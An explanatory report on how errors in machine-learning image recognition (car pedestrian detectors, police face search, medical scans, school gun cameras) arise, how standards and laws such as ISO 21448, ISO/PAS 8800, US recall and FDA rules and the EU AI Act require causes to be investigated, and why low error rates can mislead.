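# Safety and security requirements for visual recognition in deployed systems, and why the causes of errors matter

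## What do safety and security mean for a system that recognises images?

Visual recognition is the use of software to work out what a camera image contains, such as a pedestrian, a tumour, a face or a gun. Current systems use machine learning rather than hand-written rules. Developers collect and label many example images, then run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The resulting models help to steer cars, read medical scans, search police photographs and raise weapon alarms, and some of their mistakes hurt people. Safety engineering tries to keep the risk from such accidents acceptably low, while security engineering deals with people who want the system to fail. In both disciplines, engineers need to know why a model got an image wrong, because the repair depends on the cause.

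### From image to action

In a car that brakes by itself for pedestrians, a camera behind the windscreen captures a frame by turning light into a grid of pixel values. Small physical details already matter at this stage. The standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), mentions that the windscreen's optical properties can affect a camera's safety.

The frame then goes to the model. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an open demonstrator of this kind, which runs in a simulator, and explains its detection algorithm, YOLO. The algorithm divides the image into a grid of cells. For each cell, it predicts boxes that might contain an object, a confidence score for each box, and the category of the object inside. Several boxes often land on the same person, so the algorithm measures how much they overlap and drops the redundant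 ones. The output is a list of boxes, each with a category and a score.

The software ignores boxes that score below a threshold set by the developers. If the threshold is 0.5, it ignores a possible pedestrian with a score of 0.4. Tracking software links the remaining boxes from frame to frame, so it can follow one person walking in one direction even if the model finds them only in most frames. Planning software then predicts whether the car and the person will collide, and if so, the car brakes.

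In other systems, people check the model's output before anyone acts on it. British police forces run about 25,000 face searches a month against about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The software returns potential matches. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes any confirmed match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again and has to look for other evidence before acting.

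### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A classifier assigns an image, or part of one, to one of a set of categories. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) gives the usual formal description. The classifier computes one number per category, converts these numbers into estimated probabilities that add up to 1, and picks the category with the highest probability. It makes an error when that category is not the true label. Detection is harder because a detector must also find the objects and give each one a location.

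A detector can make two basic kinds of error. It can miss something that is there, or raise a false alarm by reporting something that is not. Adjusting its threshold to reduce one kind of error tends to increase the other. For example, suppose engineers test a pedestrian detector on 1,000 frames, of which 100 contain one pedestrian each and 900 contain none, and count at most one alarm per frame.

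| Threshold | Pedestrians found | Misses | False alarms | Empty frames correctly passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96 | 4 | 90 | 810 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 27 | 873 |
| 0.8 | 75 | 25 | 5 | 895 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 removes 85 false alarms and adds 21 misses. The model is the same in every row. The engineers would need a better model, a better sensor or more information about the scene to reduce both kinds of error at once.

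Which row is best depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A miss can kill the pedestrian, but a false alarm can make the car brake hard unintentionally. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, count this as a hazardous behaviour because the driver behind may run into the car. Borg and colleagues faced the same choice one step earlier, when they had to pick one model from several candidates. The formula that ranks the candidates includes a decision about how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, and they conclude that the whole project team has to agree on that decision.

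The choice can also be political. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their face search suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The chiefs' council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the disparity but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about lost leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. We can't tell from the drop alone how many of the lost matches were correct, so we don't know whether the higher threshold lost the forces many useful leads.

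A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance of being right only if someone has checked that the model's scores match its actual success rate. Training does not automatically produce this match, and Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, lists it among the properties that developers may have to require of a model.

### Error, failure and harm

An error is a wrong output from the model. A failure occurs when an error stops the whole system from doing its job. Harm is the injury or loss that may follow. The distinction matters because most errors never lead to harm.

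At 50 km/h, with a camera delivering ten frames a second, the car covers about 1.4 metres between frames. If the detector misses the pedestrian in a single frame, the tracker fills the gap, or the car brakes slightly later and harder. If the detector misses her for two seconds, the car has travelled 28 metres and may have no room left to stop. Czarnecki and Kuwajima base their whole analysis on this difference. They argue that the danger usually comes from a pattern of errors over time, such as the total time during an approach in which the detector fails to report an obstacle, whether in one stretch or several. A count of wrong frames would not distinguish twenty scattered misses from twenty in a row.

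Burton distinguishes errors from failures by what happens after the model produces a wrong output. A safety-related failure occurs when later processing does not compensate well enough for that output and the system takes an unsafe action. Even a failure does not always cause harm. A car that fails to brake on an empty road hits nobody, and a vehicle in front may pull away in time.

Harm can also begin later in the chain, when software or people misuse a correct output. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, mention a robotaxi that ran into the back of a long articulated bus. The vehicle had detected the rear half of the bus, but its tracking software discarded that detection in favour of the front half. In a face search, the software ranks photographs by similarity, and an investigator who treats the top result as an identification may arrest the wrong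 person even though the software worked as intended. This is why the Home Office insists that the results are intelligence and not evidence.

### Safety and security

In the car industry, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The definition comes from ISO 26262, the industry's older standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 also uses it. A system can meet this definition and still make errors. Some residual risk always remains, and the debate is about whether it is reasonable.

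The standards differ over what to count. According to Koopman and Widen, ISO 26262 counts only harm to people, and manufacturers in practice treat each hazard separately. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property, animals and the environment, and strongly recommends adding up the risks across the whole vehicle. Koopman and Widen think even this leaves gaps, and point to robotaxis that stopped to avoid a possible crash and got in the way of fire crews. Such a stop can leave someone waiting for an ambulance worse off, even if the system recognised everything correctly and there was no collision to record.

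Security concerns deliberate interference. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and refers attacks on a vehicle's vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. It treats ordinary misuse as a safety problem if developers can reasonably foresee it, as when a driver stops watching the road because the car seems to manage, but it does not cover tampering with the system.

The distinction between safety and security matters for engineering even when the outcome, such as a missed pedestrian, is the same. Engineers can try to estimate how often low sun or fog will occur, but an attacker looks for a condition that makes the model fail and then produces it on demand. Bahat and colleagues, who call the two kinds of mistake "natural" and "adversarial" errors, flag doubtful classifications by comparing a model's output for an image with its output for the mirror image. A large difference suggests an error of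 either kind. When they care only about natural errors, they add a second, more elaborate checking model. They explain that they can do this because no adversary is searching that model for loopholes.

Writers on computer vision often use "security" for both ideas, and some languages encourage this. For example, the official French title of ISO 21448 translates "safety" as *sécurité*. Some recognition systems are also security devices. A camera that looks for guns at a school entrance is meant to stop an attacker, who wants to avoid detection. Its false alarms are a safety problem because they can send armed police towards a child holding something harmless. The same threshold affects both how often the camera misses guns and how often it raises false alarms.

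### Why there is no faulty line of code

When conventional software fails, a programmer can in principle find the instruction that violates the specification and correct it. Safety engineering developed to handle failures of this kind, where a component breaks or a program contains a mistake, and the system deviates from its design as a result. The remedy is to find the fault or contain its effects.

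The program code of a trained model mostly performs multiplications and additions, and it performs them correctly even when the output is wrong. The model distinguishes a pedestrian from a lamp post using a very large set of numbers that training produced from examples, and none of these numbers stands for a rule that an engineer could read and find mistaken. There is often no full specification to compare the behaviour with, either. Burton observes that the training data take the place of a detailed specification. A requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open, for example, whether someone in a wheelchair or pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and how far hidden behind a parked car the system must detect pedestrians, and how many misses in a row are tolerable. Developers cannot feasibly write out the correct output for every possible image. According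 to Burton, the best they can do is state assumptions about the conditions of use and guarantees that the model must meet whenever those assumptions hold.

Ordinary bugs still occur in the software and hardware that run the model, and the older methods still apply to them. But ISO 21448 was written because a system can behave dangerously without any such fault. The standard states that the limitations behind this behaviour could also be called systematic faults, but it treats them separately because they require different measures.

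### The vocabulary of causes

ISO 21448 calls such a limit a functional insufficiency and distinguishes an insufficiency of specification from a performance insufficiency. In a hypothetical case, a car's detector misses a pedestrian at dusk, and engineers later find that dusk images were rare in the training data.

The functional insufficiency is the detector's poor ability to find people in dusk light, which is a performance insufficiency. If the written requirements had not mentioned dusk, there would also be an insufficiency of specification.

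The triggering condition is the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into an error, here the fading light together with a person in the road. An insufficiency can go for years without causing an error if no triggering condition occurs. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The system works as intended on an ordinary stretch of road, but the radar detects a slower vehicle late when that vehicle is ahead on a curve. Engineers keep lists of such conditions so that they can search them systematically. The database in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) divides broad headings, such as environmental conditions, into narrower ones, such as weather and illumination, and then into specific conditions,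 such as light, medium or heavy rain.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that ISO 21448 defines both triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies in terms of "hazardous behaviour", so defining hazardous behaviour in terms of them would be circular. In practice, engineers start from behaviour they judge dangerous and work backwards to its causes.

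The operational design domain is the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as places, weather, speeds and users. If the car's domain includes dusk, the detector is not good enough for its job. If the domain is daylight only, the car should not have been driving itself, and investigators must examine whatever was supposed to prevent that. Koopman and Widen stress that without a human driver, the duty to keep the car within its domain falls by default on the automated system, which must also respond safely when conditions change during a journey.

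A slice is a subset of images that share a property, such as pedestrians at dusk. Engineers use slices to measure the detector on the images where they suspect a weakness.

The root cause is the earliest condition whose removal would have prevented the error and others of its kind. Adding this one image to the training data might correct this error but leave the detector just as weak on the next pedestrian at dusk. Adding thousands of varied dusk images would do more. But those images may have been missing because the collection plan sent camera cars out only during office hours. Unless the plan changes, the next round of data collection will reproduce the gap, so the plan is the better candidate for the root cause. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends the earlier standards to machine learning with a similar causal model, which traces functional insufficiencies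 to their sources and derives safety requirements from them.

In Burton's version of the chain, a cause, such as a gap in the data or a limit of the model's design, leads to an insufficiency. A particular input exposes the insufficiency as a wrong output, which becomes a failure if nothing downstream catches it. It is easy to reconstruct this chain incorrectly after the event. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that many features of a scene affect the camera image without being responsible for the miss; the colour of an obstacle may or may not have mattered. The pedestrian at dusk may have worn a dark coat and stood half behind a van. If the detector also misses her at noon, in the same coat and the same place, a shortage of dusk images does not explain the error, and collecting more of them may not fix it.

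## What do laws and standards make operators find out about errors?

To learn why a detector missed the pedestrian at dusk, engineers would have to test it again in other light, without the van and with the pedestrian in a different coat. That takes time and money, so it matters who has a duty to do it. Some laws and standards explicitly require a company to find the cause of an error. Others require a report, a repair or an acceptable level of risk, and the company looks for causes only because it can't comply otherwise. Nearly all of these requirements apply to the manufacturer. The organisation that runs the system day to day, which EU law calls the deployer, is usually required to find out far less.

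### Standards for road vehicles

Car makers work with three ISO documents: ISO 26262 for malfunctions, ISO 21448 for hazards that arise without a fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 for AI. All three are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, such as a contract between a car maker and its camera software supplier. Requirements worded with "shall" bind only companies that have to conform or claim that they do.

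ISO 26262 requires developers to rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily someone could control it. The combination gives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D the most demanding. The lowest combinations are labelled "quality management", meaning that ordinary quality procedures are enough. For higher-rated hazards, developers must trace the faults that could cause them and prevent or control those faults. But the standard assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as designed, so it does not cover a detector that misses a pedestrian without any fault.

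*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, gives an example of what can escape attention as a result. A feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The car may then leave its lane and hit another vehicle. Under ISO 26262 this hazard gets only the "quality management" label, because the situation is rare and the driver remains responsible for supervising the car. Under ISO 21448 the team must examine the residual risk, because someone could be injured and the driver might not be able to prevent it. The engineers then draw a tree of possible causes, which leads back to a weakness in what the model learned.

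ISO 21448 explicitly requires developers to look for the causes of errors by identifying potential insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and then to judge whether the system responds to them acceptably. The 2022 edition added a clause on how manufacturers observe vehicles in use after release and evaluate and resolve the problems they find.

The search may turn up more than one cause. ISO (2022) gives the example of a car that steers itself on motorways while the driver supervises and a cabin camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Under one condition, the car's sensing leads it to follow a wrong path. Under another, the camera fails to detect that the driver has looked away. In this example, harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver. An investigator who explained only the wrong path would leave the camera's weakness in place.

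### The causal chain in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It applies alongside the two older standards. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a conventional pre-processing step, such as resizing images, stays under ISO 26262 even if it belongs to an AI system, while the trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800.

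In the specification's causal chain, a root cause leads to an insufficiency, which leads to a model error, which affects the vehicle's behaviour. UL Solutions, which sells compliance services, gives the example of an animal missing from the training data.

1. The root cause lies in the requirements for the training data. Their authors list vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists but forget animals, so nobody collects or labels pictures of deer.
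2. Training on this dataset produces a model with an insufficiency: it can't recognise deer.
3. A deer walks onto the road, which is the triggering condition. The model makes an error by reporting nothing or by putting the deer in the wrong category.
4. Nothing later in the system corrects the error, and the car doesn't brake. This is hazardous behaviour by the whole vehicle, and it may lead to a collision.

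Engineers can break the chain at several points. A radar might detect the deer and make the car brake despite the camera's error. The manufacturer could also keep the car off forest roads, or retrain the model with added pictures of deer. But as with the missing dusk images, only changing how the team plans its data removes the root cause.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists many of the specification's formal requirements, two of which mention root causes. The first requires developers to link each detailed safety requirement for the AI system to something that justifies it. This can be either a root cause of an insufficiency or a safety requirement for the surrounding system, so this rule alone does not require developers to look for root causes. The second, which covers datasets, is stricter. Developers must analyse their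 data for potential insufficiencies, identify the root causes, and determine whether they could lead to a violation of the safety requirements.

Hawkins applies the rules to a detector for British stop signs. The team uses about 52,000 images from German roads and checks whether they cover the weather and lighting that the car will encounter. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds artificial ones, which repairs this weakness in the data before any car has missed a sign. The example includes no investigation into why the collection had so little heavy rain, although the requirement about root causes seems to call for one.

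The example also shows how developers decide how many errors are too many. They start with the number of missed stop signs that would be acceptable in 1,000 miles of driving. They combine this with the number of frames in which each sign is visible and the car's braking distance to derive a requirement that the detector find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 takes this kind of derivation for granted, and reports that nobody has yet supplied one for Level 3 systems, which drive the car themselves but can ask a human to take over. Without such a target, a team may know the cause of an error but have no agreed basis for deciding whether the remaining errors are acceptable.

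Abbaspour and colleagues report that, after release, developers must also monitor the AI system in use, respond to unacceptable risks and re-approve any modified version before it returns to the road. These details may change. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026, and on 7 October 2026 it added a new project to its work programme, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define the terms and concepts for a series of standards.

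### US recall law and crash reports

American recall law binds manufacturers whether or not they follow an ISO standard. The federal vehicle safety statute's definition of a defect includes defects in performance, so a company can't avoid a recall merely by showing that no part was broken. A car that fails to recognise pedestrians at dusk could be defective even if its software runs exactly as its developers intended.

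Under 49 CFR Part 573, a manufacturer that determines that its vehicles or equipment have a safety-related defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, within five working days. It must describe the defect and the risk, estimate how many vehicles are affected, list the main events that led to its decision and explain how it will remedy the defect. If some of this information isn't available in time, the manufacturer submits it later.

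Part 573 does not list the root cause as a separate item, although NHTSA's report form has a field for the cause. Part 577 requires the manufacturer's letter to owners to state any operating conditions that may cause the malfunction, which ISO 21448 calls triggering conditions. If a detector performed badly at dusk, the letter would have to warn owners about that but would not have to explain why it happens.

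A company often needs to know the cause of an error to meet these duties. If some cars have faulty brakes, it may have to trace the fault to one factory or batch before it can say which cars to recall. But when every car runs the same software, the manufacturer can recall all of them without knowing why the software fails. It still needs a remedy, but it can restrict the cars' use while developing one. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter about a Waymo recall, notes that the company tightened its weather limits while it was still developing a remedy. The agency requires an amended report that describes the remedy, followed by eight quarterly and three annual progress reports.

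NHTSA also collects crash reports under its Standing General Order. The third amended version, which took effect in June 2025, covers crashes in which an automated driving system or certain driver-assistance systems were in use shortly before the impact. It applies to the manufacturers and operators it names, so a company that only runs a robotaxi fleet may have to report too. These companies must report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital, within five days, and many of the less serious crashes involving automated driving systems once a month.

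These reports describe what happened, including the weather, lighting and vehicle movements. The order does not require the company to diagnose the recognition system. NHTSA can use the reports to spot a pattern and open an investigation, in which it can demand technical information.

### Medical devices

The rules for medical devices are more direct. The corrective action clause of ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality systems, requires manufacturers to determine why a product or process failed to meet a requirement and decide whether they need to act to prevent a recurrence. They must then take any necessary action without undue delay, confirm that it does not make the device less safe and review whether it worked.

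ISO 13485 is voluntary in itself, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has incorporated the 2016 edition by reference into its quality rules, 21 CFR Part 820, with legal effect from 2 February 2026. The old rules already required manufacturers to investigate causes.

Machine learning makes it harder to say when the corrective-action clause applies. If a manufacturer states that its software finds 90% of tumours in a certain kind of scan, the software can miss about one tumour in ten and still meet its specification. A single miss therefore does not show that the software has failed a requirement, but a marked fall in the detection rate at one hospital might. A manufacturer with a vague specification could have fewer failures to explain than one that promised a result for each scanner and patient group.

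Under a separate regulation, 21 CFR Part 803, a manufacturer must report to the FDA any event in which its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The report is normally due within 30 calendar days of the manufacturer learning of the event, or within five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. The manufacturer must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause. These duties apply even if the device met its specification, so they can cover a missed tumour that the corrective-action clause might not.

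Part 803 also requires hospitals to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they don't have to find the technical cause. This division makes sense because the manufacturer has the model and its training data, while the hospital sees what happened to the patient. But the investigation then depends on someone at the hospital suspecting the software. If a radiologist and the software miss the same tumour, nobody may suspect an error until the patient returns with symptoms.

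The FDA's guidance on AI goes into more detail but does not bind manufacturers. In December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on change control plans, which let a manufacturer get specified changes to a model approved in advance. Draft guidance from January 2025 covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device and recommends that manufacturers describe their data, test performance in relevant patient groups and plan how to monitor the device in use.

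### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on providers, the companies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market under their own name. The duties discussed here apply to high-risk systems, which include systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and certain AI systems inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

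The 2026 Digital Omnibus amended the Act and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 9 requires providers to identify and analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its surroundings. Neither article requires the provider to find the root cause of each error. But a provider that knows only the system's overall error rate would struggle to show that it had analysed the foreseeable risks, because it could not say when errors were likely to occur.

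Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, to check whether the systems still comply with the Act. Deployers may supply some of these data. The findings feed into the risk analysis under Article 9, so a weakness first noticed in use should lead the provider to revise that analysis.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and certain breaches of fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link with the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. Putting off the investigation therefore does not extend the deadline. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can meet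 the deadline with an incomplete first report.

The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before an investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, engineers might want to retrain a model on the image it got wrong to see whether the error disappears. If they overwrite the only copy of the old model, nobody can test that model again. The provider does not need permission, and the article sets no waiting period. The requirement covers only alterations made during an investigation, so there is some doubt about whether it applies to an urgent update that the provider installs to protect the public. Keeping an exact copy of the old model, its settings and its input data would make it easier to fix the system quickly and still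 preserve the evidence.

Article 73 leaves most incidents with medical devices to the EU's device regulations, which have their own reporting deadlines and a similar rule about preserving evidence. Road vehicles are exempt from nearly all of the Act, including Articles 9, 15, 72 and 73. The European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements, including Articles 9 and 15, into account when it writes certain future rules for vehicles, but this obligation doesn't cover the monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73.

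### Duties concerning attacks

UN Regulation 155 covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles. Manufacturers must comply with it to get approval to sell a type of vehicle in a country that applies it. The EU has required compliance for all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not take part in this approval system.

A manufacturer must have a management system for identifying threats, testing its defences and responding to attacks and vulnerabilities. At least once a year, it must report the results of its monitoring to the approval authority. The regulation is also unusually explicit that vehicles must be equipped to supply the data investigators need to analyse attempted or successful attacks. A manufacturer therefore can't comply by repairing the damage if it has no means of finding out how the attack worked.

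The regulation defines cybersecurity as the protection of vehicles from cyber threats to their electrical or electronic components. This clearly covers an attacker who breaks into the car's network and changes the camera's images. It less clearly covers attacks such as putting a sticker on a stop sign, which can make the detector miss the sign without anyone touching the car's electronics. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so a manufacturer could leave the sticker out of both its cybersecurity analysis and its ISO 21448 analysis unless someone is responsible for comparing them.

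Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err and manipulation of training data or pre-trained components. Responding to an error as an attack requires distinguishing it from an ordinary error, so the article implies some diagnosis. But it does not apply directly to road vehicles, where the sticker on the stop sign would matter most.

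### The regimes compared, and the buyer of a camera system

| Regime | Who must act | What they must find out | When | Is a search for causes explicit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Developers that adopt it or accept it by contract | Faults that could cause a hazard | During development | Yes, for faults |
| ISO 21448 | The same | Insufficiencies and triggering conditions | During development and use | Yes |
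| ISO/PAS 8800 | The same | Causes of AI errors, including root causes of gaps in the data | During development and use | Yes |
| 49 CFR Part 573 | Vehicle and equipment manufacturers | The defect, its risk and a remedy | Five working days after determining that a defect exists | No, but a remedy often requires it |
| NHTSA's Standing General Order | Named manufacturers and operators | The circumstances of a crash | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for many others | No |
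| ISO 13485 through 21 CFR Part 820 | Device manufacturers | Causes of failures to meet requirements | Without undue delay | Yes |
| 21 CFR Part 803 | Device manufacturers | The cause of each reportable event | Report normally due within 30 days | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Foreseeable risks, and the system's link to a serious incident | Incident report due within 15 days, or sooner for some incidents | Partly |
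| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle manufacturers seeking approval | How attacks on vehicles worked | Report at least once a year | Yes, for attacks |

Most of this table does not apply to a school that buys cameras to detect guns, or to a shop that buys cameras to recognise suspected thieves. In the United States, no federal equivalent of Part 573 or Part 803 requires the vendor of a gun-detection camera, or the school using it, to report a dangerous false alarm and investigate its cause. After police confront a child because the system mistook a harmless object for a gun, the school can switch the system off, or keep using it and accept the vendor's explanation.

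General laws cover part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition without reasonable safeguards and of failing to test or track its accuracy. The settlement banned the company for five years from using the technology for surveillance. A shop can therefore be held responsible for errors made by software it bought, but the Commission acted years after customers had been harmed. Its powers also generally do not extend to public schools.

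In Great Britain, public bodies must consider how their decisions affect equality. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to live face recognition in 2020, in a case brought by Ed Bridges against South Wales Police. It found that the force had broken the law because it had never tried to verify that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The force could not simply rely on the vendor, which had kept details of its training data confidential. The duty also applies to state schools, but not to ordinary shops. It requires a public body to ask whether errors fall unequally on different groups, but not to find a technical explanation for each error.

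The AI Act will give some European buyers clearer duties. A shop that uses a high-risk face recognition system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the shop identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and the authorities, and the provider must then investigate. These rules may not cover a gun detector, because it recognises objects and does not identify people, and Annex III does not specifically list weapon detection.

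A buyer can still get some of these protections by contract, as car makers do when they require suppliers to follow ISO standards. A school could require the vendor to keep the images and model version behind each alarm, explain serious errors by a fixed date and tell it about similar errors at other schools. Reports from other schools would matter most to a school with only a few alarms a year, which could not recognise a pattern from its own records.

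## Why is a low error rate not enough?

A school that cannot investigate its own alarms could instead ask the vendor for the software's error rate, the share of images it gets wrong. Error rates are easy to compare or write into a contract, and measuring them does not require understanding the model. But an error rate describes the software's performance on a particular set of test images. A buyer who relies on it can misjudge the risk if conditions change, if the dangerous errors are too rare to appear in a test, if two safeguards fail together, or if the system processes so many images that even a tiny error rate produces frequent mistakes.

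### When the light changes

Suppose engineers test two pedestrian detectors on the same 10,000 images, 200 of them taken at dusk. Each detector gets 100 images wrong, an error rate of 1%. The first fails at about the same rate at dusk as in other light, with about 2 errors at dusk and 98 elsewhere. The second makes 60 errors at dusk and 40 elsewhere, so it fails on 30% of the dusk images and about 0.4% of the rest.

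In winter, the share of camera images taken at dusk rises from 2% to 10%, or 1,000 of 10,000 new images. The second detector gets 300 of these wrong, plus about 37 of the other 9,000, so its error rate is now about 3.4%. The first detector's error rate stays at 1%.

| Share of images at dusk | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 2% (the test) | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 1% | 3.4% |
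| 50% | 1% | 15.2% |

The second detector is the better choice for a car that drives only in full daylight. The engineers can work this out without knowing why it fails at dusk, as long as they counted the dusk images separately. But they need to know the cause to predict how it will perform in conditions they haven't measured. If the cause is low contrast, the detector will probably struggle in fog and tunnels too. If it is glare from headlights, a wet road at night could be worse than dusk. The 30% can also change in a new city, for example if the model relies on a shortcut that doesn't work there.

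### Errors too rare to find by testing

Engineers might hope to avoid the problem by testing until they find no errors at all. How much does a clean test prove? Let *p* be the unknown probability of an error on one image. If the images are independent trials, the probability of getting through *n* of them without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

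(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 images without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000.

The same rule applies to crashes per mile when crashes are rare. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, publishes its crash rates next to a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Through June 2026, it had recorded no crash causing serious injury or death in three of its five areas. The last two columns below are simple calculations from its figures.

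| Area | Driverless miles | Human benchmark (serious crashes per million miles) | Crashes expected at the human rate | 95% upper bound for Waymo (per million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 1.9 | 0.35 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 10.1 | 0.04 |

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, Los Angeles and Austin, but the strength of the evidence varies a lot. The Atlanta record is compatible with a rate well above that of human drivers. In Los Angeles, the upper bound is less than a third of the human rate. Austin is borderline. The zero counts are also somewhat provisional, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't obtain the police report in time.

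Fatal crashes are rarer still. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate for human drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A company would have to drive roughly 214 to 273 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was no higher. A single fatal crash would increase the required distance by more than half.

The rule also depends on two assumptions that tests of recognition software often break. One is that the trials are independent. At ten frames a second, 10,000 frames are less than 17 minutes of video, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the video shows only 50 different pedestrians, the number of independent trials is closer to 50, and the upper bound is about 6% instead of 0.03%.

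The other assumption is that the test images are representative of what the system will meet. If only 200 of the 10,000 images show dusk, a test with no errors establishes only that the error rate at dusk is below 1.5%. A test set stops being representative once engineers have used it to correct the model, because they have removed the particular errors it happened to reveal. A random sample also cannot represent the inputs an attacker would choose.

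### Backups that fail together

Many systems have a second channel in case the first fails. A car may combine a camera with a radar, and a gun detection company may have a person check each image before alerting a school. Suppose each of two channels misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as very heavy rain. That cause alone makes both channels miss one pedestrian in 10,000. The remaining misses coincide for less than one pedestrian in a million, so the pair misses about 100 times as many pedestrians as the engineers calculated by multiplying.

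Improving each channel separately barely reduces the pair's error rate. If the engineers eliminate nine-tenths of the misses that the channels don't share, each channel's error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,300, but the pair still misses about 1 in 10,000. To do better, the engineers have to deal with the shared cause. It might be a dirty windscreen in front of two cameras, or training images without wheelchair users that two different models learned from. A human reviewer who sees only the blurred frame that misled the software may make the same mistake.

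A figure like one in a million is hard to confirm directly because, by the rule of three, engineers would need to test the system on three million pedestrians without a joint miss. They can check for overlap more easily by collecting 1,000 of the first channel's misses and running the second channel on them. If the channels were independent, the second would miss about one of these pedestrians, but in this example it would miss about 100.

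### Tiny rates and millions of frames

The opposite problem arises when a system examines an enormous number of images. Baltimore County's schools, where a false alarm in October 2025 brought police to a group of students, had connected gun detection software to more than 7,000 cameras, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?* Suppose that 7,000 cameras each supply one frame a second for ten hours a day. That makes 252 million frames a day. If the software raises a false alarm on only 1 frame in 100 million, the district gets about 2.5 false alarms a day, or about 450 in a school year of 180 days. (The frame rate and the false-alarm rate are invented.)

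Real guns are rare in schools. If one came into view three times in that year and the software detected it every time, only about one alarm in 150 would be real. With 300 visible guns a year, about 40% of the same software's alarms would be real. The proportion of correct alarms therefore depends on both the model and the base rate, which is how common guns are where the cameras are.

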